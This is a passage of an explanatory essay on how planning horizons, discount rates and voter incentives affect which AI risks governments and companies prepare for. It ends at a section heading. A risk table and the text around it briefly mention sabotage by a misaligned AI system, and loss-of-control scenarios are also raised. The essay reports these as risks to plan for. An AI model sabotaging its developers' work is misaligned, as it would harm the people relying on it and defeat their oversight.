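# How the planning horizon shapes which AI risks institutions prepare for

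## What is a planning horizon, and where do institutions set one?

A planning horizon is how far ahead an institution looks when it decides what to prepare for. Every institution has one, even if it is unwritten. A company may look as far as its next report and a finance ministry as far as the end of its budget, while railway and pension planners look decades ahead. Harms that could arrive beyond an institution's horizon tend to get little money and few staff. The choice of horizon matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some harms are already here, other expected harms may be years away, and experts disagree about how many years.

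For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked people in business, government, universities and civil society to score the severity of 33 global risks from 1 to 7. In the survey, conducted in August and September 2025, they scored each risk once for the next two years and once for the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest climb of any risk on the list, according to the Forum. In *We asked experts about the greatest risks facing the world*, a video about the previous edition, the Forum gave the ranks as 31st and 6th and wondered whether the experts had grown complacent about the near future.

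Complacency is one reading. The World Economic Forum itself suggests two others: respondents may see AI harms as still fairly distant, or they may have counted them under another heading, such as misinformation, which came 2nd over two years. If they did the second, then AI was in view all along under a different name and the horizon explains less than it seems to. Ranks also move when other risks move. "Geoeconomic confrontation", meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and the like as weapons, fell from 1st over two years to 19th over ten and so left room above. (AI's own severity score did rise, by one of the largest margins in the survey.)

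AI ranked 8th for the year 2026 alone, but that ranking comes from a separate question. According to the World Economic Forum's notes on method, each respondent picked the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis that year. Four per cent chose AI, or about fifty of the 1,302 people who answered. Fifty people can move a risk well up a ranking of first choices while barely changing an average of more than a thousand scores. The ranking therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as the number of years it covers.

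### Four periods that go by the same name

When people talk about an institution's "horizon" they may mean any of four things.

The assessment window is the period over which an institution judges a risk's likelihood. UK officials judge malicious risks over two years and accidents and natural hazards over five, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanies the public list of emergencies the country prepares for. For a cyberattack that uses AI, they therefore estimate the chance over the next two years only. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once within the window. A likelihood of 5 per cent therefore means very little unless the window is also given, such as two years or fifty.

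The review interval is the time between one assessment and the next. The United Nations published its first Global Risk Report in 2024 and rated AI again in the 2026 edition. Companies can use much shorter intervals. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publishes a safety framework that sets out its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. It issued five versions of the framework between February and July 2026.

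Another planning horizon is the budget period, the years for which an institution has promised money. The UK's science department, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most powerful models, for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Budgets can change before the period ends. In October 2026, during the first of those years, ministers announced another £120 million for the institute, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

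The strategy period is the time for which an institution sets its aims. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists AI among the country's "longer term challenges" but sets its three objectives for the current Parliament, which can last at most five years.

An institution can review risks often without looking far ahead. A safety team, for example, can reassess a model every month and never consider anything beyond the next release. A four-year budget shows when the money ends but gives little indication of how far ahead the staff are thinking. The assessment window, meaning the period over which an institution assesses risks, is closest to its planning horizon, though a shorter budget can limit how far ahead it prepares. A ministry that assesses risks over ten years but funds safeguards one year at a time may, in practice, prepare for about one year.

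### When a harm begins, how fast it unfolds, how long the defence takes

A risk's timing has three parts that vary separately: when the harm could begin, how fast it then unfolds, and the lead time of its safeguards, meaning how long they take to get from decision to working order. Calling a risk "near" or "far" describes only part of this timing.

Near-term risks often develop slowly. Computer systems that help officials decide on parole have already shown racial bias, and if such systems spread, the damage to equality could build for decades without ever seeming like an emergency. Distant, sudden risks once dominated discussion of human-level AI. The University of Cambridge paper *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* urged researchers not to focus only on scenarios in which human-level AI arrives abruptly.

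Official categories can blur the two properties. The UK government divides risks into acute ones, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, and chronic ones, which gradually erode security, the economy or way of life. It classes AI as chronic. In reply to a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the government treats AI as a chronic risk. Yet a loss of control could happen quickly. The government does require officials to show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, so AI enters the list of emergencies indirectly, as something that makes a cyberattack more likely or more harmful.

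How early an institution must start preparing depends more on the safeguard than on the risk. To reduce the danger that AI helps somebody make a biological weapon, a developer can tighten its own model's filters fairly quickly, but a country's defences against disease take longer to build. The Cabinet Office describes a strategy, published in 2023, that aims to make the UK resilient to biological risks by 2030. An institution that looks only five years ahead will start a seven-year safeguard too late, unless a nearer danger justifies the same work.

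Waiting for better evidence uses up lead time too. The University of Cambridge essay cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people cannot predict a technology's effects well early on, and by the time the effects are plain it is often too late to change them. The essay suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead, where current trends still give some guidance and little is fixed yet. It offers that range as a hope and does not test it. The range also assumes that trends stay stable long enough to be useful, which is doubtful for AI.

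### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

AI researchers have argued about horizons for years, mostly in terms of "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels conflate four dimensions, each a matter of degree. They are capabilities (whether a problem comes from today's systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (when society feels the consequences), certainty (how well people understand the problem), and extremity (how large the harm could be).

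Their evidence was the definitions in use. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society was "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly with far more advanced AI. A problem can satisfy both definitions or neither. Today's systems may have effects that last for generations, and a much more capable system could do harm on its first day of use.

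The mixture also makes it hard to see what people disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who argued against treating superhuman AI as an existential threat by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never claimed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the argument over dates as a proxy for a disagreement mainly about whether work on the problem now was important and likely to make progress. Andrew Ng's well-known remark that worrying about advanced AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars was partly about this too, since he complained that nobody could work on the problem "productively" yet.

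Three AI risks show how the dimensions can vary independently. One is the biased decision system. The other two, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), are AI that helps people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, and sabotage by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
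|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decision systems entrench inequality | Today's systems | Already under way, could last decades | High for the bias, low for permanent inequality | Usually moderate for each person, across very many people |
| AI helps people make chemical or biological weapons | Today's systems or slightly better ones | Immediate, once somebody attacks | Fair for the mechanism, low for the chance of an attack | Very high |
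| A misaligned AI system commits sabotage | Systems that act on their own with wide access | Possibly long after the act | Low | Highest, since it could raise the odds of a global catastrophe |

No risk in the table is near-term or long-term in every column. The first combines current technology with lasting effects, a combination that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected and that they worked on themselves. The weapons risk is extreme enough for people to class it as a far-future risk, although Anthropic already runs safeguards against it. Sabotage is the hardest to place. In 2020 it would have been at the long-term end of every column. By July 2026 the technology was close, but evidence about the danger was still thin. Anthropic expected the risk to apply first to systems already in heavy use inside AI companies, and only later to systems in government.

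Prunkl and Whittlestone analysed a handful of definitions and did not count what researchers or institutions worked on, so their claim of neglect rests on their own knowledge of the field. They also concede that their four dimensions overlap, since anyone who studies very large harms usually has to accept more speculation. The dimensions include neither speed nor lead time, though these may matter most to an institution with a budget to allocate.

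### The claim, and four other ways to explain the same gap

The claim to test is that institutions neglect some AI risks because those risks lie beyond their planning horizon, and that they would prepare for them if they looked further ahead. But an institution can leave a risk alone for at least four other reasons, and a longer horizon would not directly address any of them.

An institution may leave a risk within its planning horizon untested because the risk is hard to measure. Anthropic sets a threshold for AI that could automate the work of top research teams in fields including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess", although all the fields share the same threshold and horizon.

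The remedy may also be too burdensome, especially for a firm with rivals. Anthropic publishes one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt and a more demanding list that it thinks the whole industry needs. It declines to commit to the second list unilaterally because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. The company has already identified the risk and a remedy, and a longer planning horizon would not change what its competitors do.

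A risk may also be politically unwelcome, which is harder to document because officials rarely put it in writing. In the UN's 2026 survey, as reported in Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), respondents ranked "technology-driven power concentration" 22nd of 28 risks for how ready international institutions are to deal with it. Some of the governments and companies that would have to act on that risk also stand to gain from it, and that alone could explain a low score whatever the planning horizon.

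The last possibility is that the institution has considered the risk and judged it unlikely, in which case it may not be neglecting it. Some of the Forum's respondents presumably gave AI a low two-year score because they had thought about the next two years and expected them to go reasonably well.

Existing surveys do not separate these explanations well. The insurer AXA asks experts each year about emerging risks, and its 2024 edition covered the next five to ten years (Carrier Management, 2024). In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), AI and big data ranked first among experts, up from fourth in 2025. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, only 9 per cent thought public authorities were well prepared for it. That fits the horizon claim if the experts look ten years ahead and the authorities look two. But 54 per cent of the same experts called AI a rapidly emerging risk,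 and such a risk should fall within almost any planning horizon. The UN's respondents gave separate ratings for how soon each risk might strike and how ready institutions are for it, and they placed AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 for readiness. Both surveys record opinions about institutions' preparations, which are weaker evidence than records of the preparations themselves.

The explanations also affect one another. The UK government assesses malicious risks over two years because malicious threats "can change much more quickly" than accidents and natural hazards. In that case uncertainty led to the short window, and officials would have little reason to trust a likelihood estimated over ten years. A fair test would change only the horizon. The Forum's survey comes close, since the same people scored the same risk on the same scale over different numbers of years. It shows that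 concern about AI changes with the horizon, but not whether funding and staffing would change too, because respondents didn't have to spend money or assign staff.

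## How can the horizon alone change which risks come first?

Two institutions can agree on every fact about two risks and still rank them in opposite orders, because one of them looks further ahead. The calculation starts from the hazard rate, which is the chance that a harm occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. For an assessment window of H years, the chance of at least one event is

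P(H) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_H)

where h₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on. Each bracket is the chance of getting through one year unharmed. Their product is the chance of getting through the whole window, and one minus that product is the chance of at least one event.

Suppose there are two risks. Risk A has a 2 per cent chance of occurring every year. Risk B cannot occur for the first three years, perhaps because it needs a technology that nobody has built yet. After that, it has a 10 per cent chance of occurring every year.

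| Window | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0% | 0% |
| 3 years | 5.9% | 0% |
| 4 years | 7.8% | 10% |
| 5 years | 9.6% | 19% |
| 10 years | 18% | 52% |

An institution that looks two or three years ahead puts A first and has no reason to list B. With a four-year window B moves ahead, and over ten years it is almost three times as likely as A. The institution's beliefs about both risks are the same in every case. Severity doesn't raise B's rank in the short windows. Even if B would do a hundred times as much damage as A, its expected damage over two years is zero, because it has no chance of happening in that time.

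The order of risks can reverse only if at least one hazard rate changes over time. A steady 2 per cent risk stays below a steady 3 per cent risk, so an institution whose risks are all steady would get the same order over almost any window. AI risks are less likely to be steady because the models' abilities change from year to year. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI far higher over ten years than over two. They scored severity, not likelihood, so their answers do not measure this effect directly, but a belief that AI's dangers are growing faster than other dangers would produce a similar rise in the ranking.

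The example also depends on B's two-year chance being exactly zero, and few people could defend such a precise start date for an AI risk. If an assessor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B's 10 per cent a year has already begun, B scores 3.8 per cent over two years, almost level with A. Assessors who enter zero because the central forecast puts B's start after the two years ignore the chance that the forecast is wrong, so some of the apparent effect of a short horizon may be overconfidence about dates.

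Using different windows for different risks causes a smaller problem. UK officials judge the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of accidents over five, so an event with a steady 2 per cent chance each year would score 4 per cent if it were an attack and 9.6 per cent if it were an accident. If a risk is steady, readers can correct for this by converting the score back to a yearly rate. A likelihood of 5 per cent is about 2.5 per cent a year over a two-year window and 0.1 per cent a year over a fifty-year one. For a risk like B the conversion is misleading, because it assigns some of the danger to years that are in fact safe.

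Very long windows also have faults. Over a century, A reaches 87 per cent and B is almost certain, so the scores show little more than that both will probably happen. Long windows also hide how soon a risk could occur. A risk with a 52 per cent chance of occurring next year and no chance afterwards would have the same ten-year score as B, but would leave far less time to prepare. Publishing yearly rates would solve both problems if assessors could estimate them, but it is very uncertain whether they can for AI.

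### Adding the time it takes to build a safeguard

A late warning does no harm by itself. It does harm when the safeguard takes longer to build than the warning allows.

Suppose B's safeguard takes four years to put in place, and the institution uses a rolling two-year window, which always covers the next two years. B becomes possible three years from now. The institution first sees it one year from now, starts work at once and finishes five years from now. By then B has been possible for two years, and the chance that it has already occurred is 19 per cent. An institution with a rolling five-year window would have seen B two years ago and started work then, so its safeguard would be ready two years from now, a year before B becomes possible.

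In general, the number of exposed years does not depend on when B starts. It equals the lead time minus the horizon if the lead time is longer than the horizon, and zero otherwise. To avoid exposed years, the horizon must be at least as long as the lead time.

Because lead times differ so much from one safeguard to the next, a single institution may need several horizons.

In practice, each horizon has to be longer than the lead time, because institutions review their risks only at intervals. Suppose the institution with the two-year window reviews its risks every two years. If B falls just outside the window at one review, the institution will not see it until the next, when B is about to begin. It then faces four years of exposure and a 34 per cent chance of harm. To be safe, the horizon should cover the lead time, the review interval and the time the institution takes to agree on funding.

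An institution that sees a risk early doesn't have to act early. With a ten-year window, it would have spotted B seven years ago and could have built the safeguard so early that it sat unused for six years before B began. It could instead have noted the latest date for starting work and waited until then.

### Cut-offs and discount rates

A window is a crude way to give the future less weight, since everything inside it counts in full and everything outside counts for nothing. Economists usually prefer discounting, which marks down future costs and benefits a little more for each year of delay. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) explains it as treating £100 today as worth more than the promise of £100 later. The formula is

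present value = net benefit in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate and the net benefit is in real terms, with inflation already taken out.

For more than twenty years, British officials used an annual discount rate of 3.5 per cent. At that rate, a harm ten years away keeps 71 per cent of its weight, according to the tables in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026). The Treasury lowered the rate for distant years, to 3 per cent from year 31 and 2.5 per cent from year 76, so a harm a hundred years away keeps about 5 per cent of its weight. At a constant 3.5 per cent, it would keep about 3 per cent.

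The rate has since changed. The ministry commissioned a review from two economists, Freeman and Groom. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended a starting rate of 3 per cent, falling to 2.5 per cent from year 31 and 2.25 per cent from year 76. The finance minister confirmed the headline cut to 3 per cent in the autumn Budget (University of York, 2026) and promised a review of the rate every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the official manual for judging public spending, has reflected the new approach since 28 October 2026.

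The US government has lowered its discount rates and then raised them again. In 2003, the White House told agencies to use both 3 and 7 per cent in Circular A-4, its instructions for weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. A revision in November 2023 dropped the 7 per cent rate and set a default of 2 per cent, with lower rates for effects after 2079. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the Office of Management and Budget rescinded the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. That April, the office's director made a parallel change for federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), which revoked guidelines from 2023 and restored those of 1992.

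The reversal on regulations followed an executive order from President Trump. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reported experts' objection that the law requires peer review of such guidance, and that nearly ten months after the order the government had not called for any. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency had kept 2 per cent as the default rate in its software for valuing cleaner air and told staff to enter the new rates by hand. The White House's regulatory office (OIRA) uses 7 per cent in its accounts under the same order. In a worked example from OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins in 2025 is recorded as $187 million in 2024 terms.

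Disputes over the discount rate matter a great deal for harms several decades away. Preventing $1 billion of damage thirty years from now is worth $552 million today at 2 per cent and $131 million at 7 per cent. For harms ten years away, the choice of rate makes much less difference than a cut-off, which gives no value to preventing any harm beyond it.

| Rule | Weight left after 10 years | Weight left after 100 years |
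|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 82% | 14% |
| 3% throughout | 74% | 5% |
| 3.5% throughout | 71% | 3% |
| 7% throughout | 51% | 0.1% |
| Freeman and Groom's standard schedule | 74% | 8% |
| Two-year cut-off | 0% | 0% |

Shortening the horizon changes the order of risks A and B more readily than discounting does. Suppose that each harm can happen only once and would do £1 billion of damage. Over ten years, with no discounting, the expected damage is £183 million from A and £522 million from B. Discounting at 3.5 per cent a year reduces these figures to £153 million and £417 million, and at 7 per cent to £130 million and £337 million, so B stays well ahead. A would overtake B only if the rate passed 60 per cent a year. With a two-year horizon, A comes first even without discounting.

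So a government could adopt the lowest discount rate on the list and still neglect B if the officials who identify its risks look only two years ahead. A government with a high discount rate and a long window would still find B. Since 2018, the UK's HM Treasury has also had a formal cut-off for present-value calculations, but it is much further away, at 125 years.

### Why the official rate falls for distant years

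The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known case for declining discount rates in 1998. Because nobody knows the right rate for the next century, he argued for averaging the weights that the possible rates would give a future benefit. Averaging the rates themselves produces too high a rate, which gives distant benefits too little weight.

If the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, the two rates leave 91 and 61 per cent of the weight after ten years. The average is 76 per cent, equivalent to a single rate of 2.8 per cent. After a hundred years they leave 37 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The average is then about 19 per cent, equivalent to a single rate of 1.7 per cent, whereas a constant 3 per cent, the midpoint, would leave only 5 per cent. The 5 per cent rate has almost no influence on the distant average because it leaves so little weight by then.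 The longer the horizon, the closer the effective rate gets to the lowest rate that might be right.

The evidence supports official discount rates that fall more slowly with the horizon than Britain's had. The old schedule came from a model fitted to historic American interest rates. Freeman and Groom refitted it to British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations in growth produced hardly any decline. They found a substantial decline only when they allowed for a possible lasting period of slow growth, which many of the people they surveyed expected. Their rates fall by 0.75 percentage points over a century, compared with a full point under the old schedule. They also warn that small changes in the assumptions can change the results greatly at very long horizons, and beyond 125 years they would replace the standard rates with a separate analysis of who gains and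 loses.

### Discounting lives

The ethical objection to discounting is that a death in a hundred years is as bad as a death today. Applying a constant discount rate of 3.5 per cent to lives treats one death now as equal to 31 deaths a century from now. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared distance in time to distance in space, since nobody thinks a death matters less because it happens a thousand miles away. Frank Ramsey, after whom economists named the formula behind the British rate, also rejected discounting for time alone.

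The usual reply is that most of the rate has nothing to do with caring less about later people. The formula for the old British rate was

r = δ + μg + L

and the 3.5 per cent was the sum of three parts. Pure time preference, δ, is impatience and nothing else, and it came to 0.5 per cent. The wealth effect, μg, came to 2 per cent. It multiplies the expected yearly growth in consumption (g) by a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (μ). The last part, L, was a 1 per cent allowance for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals normally leave out. Parfit's objection is aimed at δ.

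The reply works for money, but the wealth effect does not obviously apply to lives, because a year of life does not lose value when incomes rise. HM Treasury accepted this in its February guidance and discounted effects on life and health at 1.5 per cent, falling slightly in later decades. At those rates, one death today counts as much as three to four deaths a century from now. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Hayden Holmes adds that people cannot save health as they can money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate health rate for consistency. They would convert health into money, let its value rise as people get richer, and apply the ordinary rate. This disagreement is more about accounting than ethics, because if the value of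 health grew by 2 per cent a year, present values under the old guidance would barely change.

L is harder to defend when the project under review is meant to prevent a catastrophe. It makes sense to give less weight to the benefits of a new railway in 2090 if there may be nobody left to use it. But a safeguard against such a catastrophe reduces the probability that L is meant to reflect. Freeman and Groom point out that, under the old guidance, L mixed existential risk, individual deaths and obsolescence in unspecified proportions. They would turn it into an adjustment that counts against projects whose benefits arrive mostly in good times and in favour of projects that protect against disasters.

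That last proposal would help some AI safeguards. Freeman and Groom would discount pandemic preparedness, for example, at only 1.5 per cent for the first thirty years, because it is most valuable when society is suddenly much poorer and each pound is worth more. A harm prevented ten years from now would keep 86 per cent of its weight, and one prevented a hundred years from now would keep about a third. Defences against an engineered disease would seem to qualify whether or not the attacker used AI. But officials would need the ministry's consent for each exception.

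Another reply is that we should give future welfare somewhat less weight simply because it comes later. Otherwise, if investments keep paying a return, people alive now may have to give up most of their income for later generations. The economist Kenneth Arrow therefore accepted some of this discounting, known as pure time preference. Parfit concluded instead that morality can demand only so much sacrifice, which leaves later deaths just as bad as earlier ones. Parfit's answer seems better because it limits the sacrifice directly, while discounting does so only incidentally.

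Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change concluded that pure time preference was indefensible where a decision irreversibly moves significant wealth from the future to the present. British officials therefore compromised in the February guidance. For projects that run beyond fifty years, it required a second calculation without pure time preference, which raises the weight given to effects a hundred years away from about 5 per cent to about 8. Freeman and Groom would scrap this calculation and publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness openly.

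Whether to discount future lives out of impatience matters little for most decisions about AI. A discount rate of half a per cent a year reduces the weight of a life by about 5 per cent over ten years. But an official who assesses risks over only two years gives no weight to deaths in the third year, even if they refuse on principle to discount lives.

### When a short window is enough

Looking further ahead costs money, because staff have to produce the forecasts and the institution may pay for safeguards against dangers that never arrive. By the lead-time rule, an institution loses nothing by using a short window when safeguards are quick to build. If a company can fix a problem in three months and checks for new ones every month, a six-month window gives it more than enough time, and a ten-year forecast of the same problem would not get the fix built any sooner.

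With slow safeguards, the answer depends on how far the institution can trust its long-range forecasts. Go back to B, with its four-year safeguard and £1 billion of damage. The institution can start in good time on the strength of a long forecast, or wait until B enters its two-year window. Waiting means two exposed years and an expected loss of £190 million if B is real. Starting early means paying for a useless safeguard if B is a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the forecast is right, C the cost of the safeguard and E the expected loss from waiting. Starting early is the better choice when

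(1 − p) × C < p × E

If the forecast is as likely to be right as wrong, the institution should start early on any safeguard that costs less than £190 million. If the forecast has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the limit falls to about £21 million. An unreliable forecast can still justify the cheaper precautions, but acting on many such forecasts will use up a budget quickly. That strain on the budget is the best argument for the UK's two-year window for malicious threats, which change fast and are therefore hard to forecast.

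The calculation assumes that the institution will recognise B as soon as B comes within two years. That is optimistic for AI, because a new model may turn out to have a dangerous ability that its developers had expected much later. The calculation also assumes that the institution can measure and survive the loss, however large. For irreversible harms, such as extinction, Freeman and Groom recommend real options analysis, a method that puts a value on being able to decide later. Waiting for better evidence preserves that ability only until the harm happens.

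The same method suggests how an institution can manage with a short window. Many safeguards start with a slow, cheap stage, such as design work, obtaining legal powers or training staff, before an expensive one. If the institution has finished two years of design for B's safeguard, only two years of construction remain, so a two-year window gives enough warning. It may never need the safeguard it has partly paid for, but it can delay the larger expense until B is close enough to forecast with some confidence.

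## Why do voters, politicians and budgets favour the next few years?

Even the cheap first stage of a safeguard requires somebody to pay now for a later benefit, and people often turn down such offers. Economists and psychologists measure this reluctance by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. From the answers, they estimate a personal discount rate, which works like the official rates that finance ministries set but is based on people's choices.

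Two formulas compete to describe those choices. Exponential discounting is the same calculation as a constant official rate, so a sum loses the same share of its value every year. Under hyperbolic discounting it loses a large share at first and a smaller share in each later year:

value today = sum ÷ (1 + k × t)

Here t is the delay in years and k measures how steeply the person discounts. If k and the exponential rate are both 30 per cent, the formulas give the same discount for a one-year delay but different discounts for longer delays.

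| Offer | Exponential value | Hyperbolic value |
|---|---|---|
| £100 now | £100 | £100 |
| £120 in 1 year | £92 | £92 |
| £100 in 10 years | £7.30 | £25 |
| £120 in 11 years | £6.70 | £28 |

An exponential discounter and a hyperbolic discounter may both take £100 now over £120 next year. If both payments are moved back ten years, the exponential discounter still prefers the £100, but the hyperbolic discounter would rather wait the extra year for the £120. When the ten years are up, the hyperbolic discounter switches back and takes the £100. Similarly, a minister can sincerely promise to fund flood defences in the next budget, then put them off again when that budget comes round.

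The table also shows that after the first year, the hyperbolic discounter gives the future more weight than the exponential discounter does, and after ten years more than three times as much. People who blame short-termism on hyperbolic discounting tend to miss this.

Measured discount rates vary widely. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, reviewed three decades of research and found implied yearly rates from minus 6 per cent, for people who would rather wait, to infinity, for people whom no later sum would satisfy. In one experiment they describe, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a month's wait, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years. With continuous compounding, those answers imply yearly rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. In 2022, Kai Ruggeri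 and colleagues reported the familiar departures from exponential discounting in the choices about money of more than 13,000 people in 61 countries.

This evidence supports the hyperbolic formula mainly for short delays, because most of the fall in discount rates happens early. When Frederick and colleagues set aside the studies with delays of a year or less, they found almost no relation between the length of the delay and the measured rate. So hyperbolic discounting explains why people put things off for a few months better than it explains why a government looks two years ahead and not ten.

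There are other reasons to be careful about applying findings on individuals to institutions. An official who turns down a long-term project isn't giving up a personal payment, and usually has a manual that prescribes a discount rate. Participants in the experiments may also refuse a later payment either out of impatience or because they doubt it will come, and according to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, standard methods tend to conflate the two. Private impatience most plausibly leads to public neglect through elections, where researchers can study votes and public spending directly.

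### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. They added up what each of the country's 3,141 counties had received in the three years before each election, leaving out those in Alaska, which doesn't report votes by county. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so the fact that a county always floods, or always votes Republican, could not by itself explain what they found.

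Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 a head in a county, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, which works out to about $27,000 per extra vote. Voters did not detectably reward preparedness spending. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Federal spending leaned the same way. From 1985 to 2004, Washington spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief grew from $5.00 a head before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53. (The second figure leaves out grants to fire services, which grew sharply after the attacks of September 2001 and were mostly about terrorism.)

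Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by checking whether counties that received more preparedness spending later suffered less damage. A 1 per cent rise in spending over two election cycles was associated with a 0.105 per cent fall in damage during the next cycle. Nationally, that extra 1 per cent would cost $6.7 million and prevent $49.4 million of damage, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. The benefits continue in later cycles, and they total about $15 per dollar after discounting by 6 per cent a year for wear on flood defences and 4 per cent for the interest the money could have earned.

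People often quote the $15 figure, usually without its uncertainty. The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, so the plausible saving in a single cycle ranges from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, which is above break-even even at the low end. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund. If officials do the most urgent work first, the next project will save less.

The $7 saving is more relevant to planning horizons than the $15 saving because it arrives by the following presidential term. A government would only need to look one election beyond the next to want it, but voters gave presidents no reason to look that far ahead.

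Despite the paper's title, its tests do not support the simplest account of short-sighted voters, that they remember only the recent past. If they did, spending in the last year before an election should have moved more votes than spending over three years, but the effects were similar. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) points out that this test compared periods only about two years apart, which may be too little for a difference to show. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit is probably not the main explanation.

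Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared goods such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending went almost entirely to shared goods, with only 0.4 per cent going to individuals. That was too little for Healy and Malhotra to tell whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them.

The New Orleans levees show how this incentive can play out. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to strengthen the city's flood defences by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, which must explain some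 of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### What voters want and what they can see

Votes are indirect evidence of what people want. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. They explained the difference between disaster prevention and relief and warned that more spending might mean higher taxes. In the first survey, 69 per cent of respondents said they would put prevention first, and 20 per cent said relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

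The researchers then described a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief, the reverse of the pattern in the county data.

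People can approve of prevention in a survey like this without giving anything up, and Gilens and colleagues tried to address this objection in several ways. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30 per cent brought up prevention, while 33 per cent brought up relief. Opposing arguments changed opinions only a little. They also collected state ballot measures on disaster preparedness from 1990 to 2022. Voters had passed 82 per cent of the preparedness referendums that legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. However, there were only eleven of these preparedness referendums, and one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73 per cent. Supporters also timed some of the votes to follow a disaster.

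I would not throw out either set of results, one might say on reading them together, because they answer different questions.

The survey's respondents had a plain description of the governor's record when they chose. Actual voters in 1996 had probably never heard how much the federal government spent on flood control in their county. Voters can favour prevention and still not reward it, and a president who wants votes will then underspend on it regardless of poll results.

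Politicians may also misread the public. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports, citing research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A legislator who believes that has little reason to publicise preparedness work, so voters may not hear about it.

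In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans about a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage, randomly setting its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support varied with the price and, in a second experiment, with information about how well such projects work. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference to people's views. This is evidence against the expectation that a first serious AI accident would turn the public into lasting supporters of preparation.

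Safety testing of AI models has most of the features of the spending that voters did not reward in the county data. Everybody shares the benefit, and when the testing works, nothing happens. Nobody has done a similar study for AI, and there may not yet have been enough elections or spending to do one.

### Election-year economics

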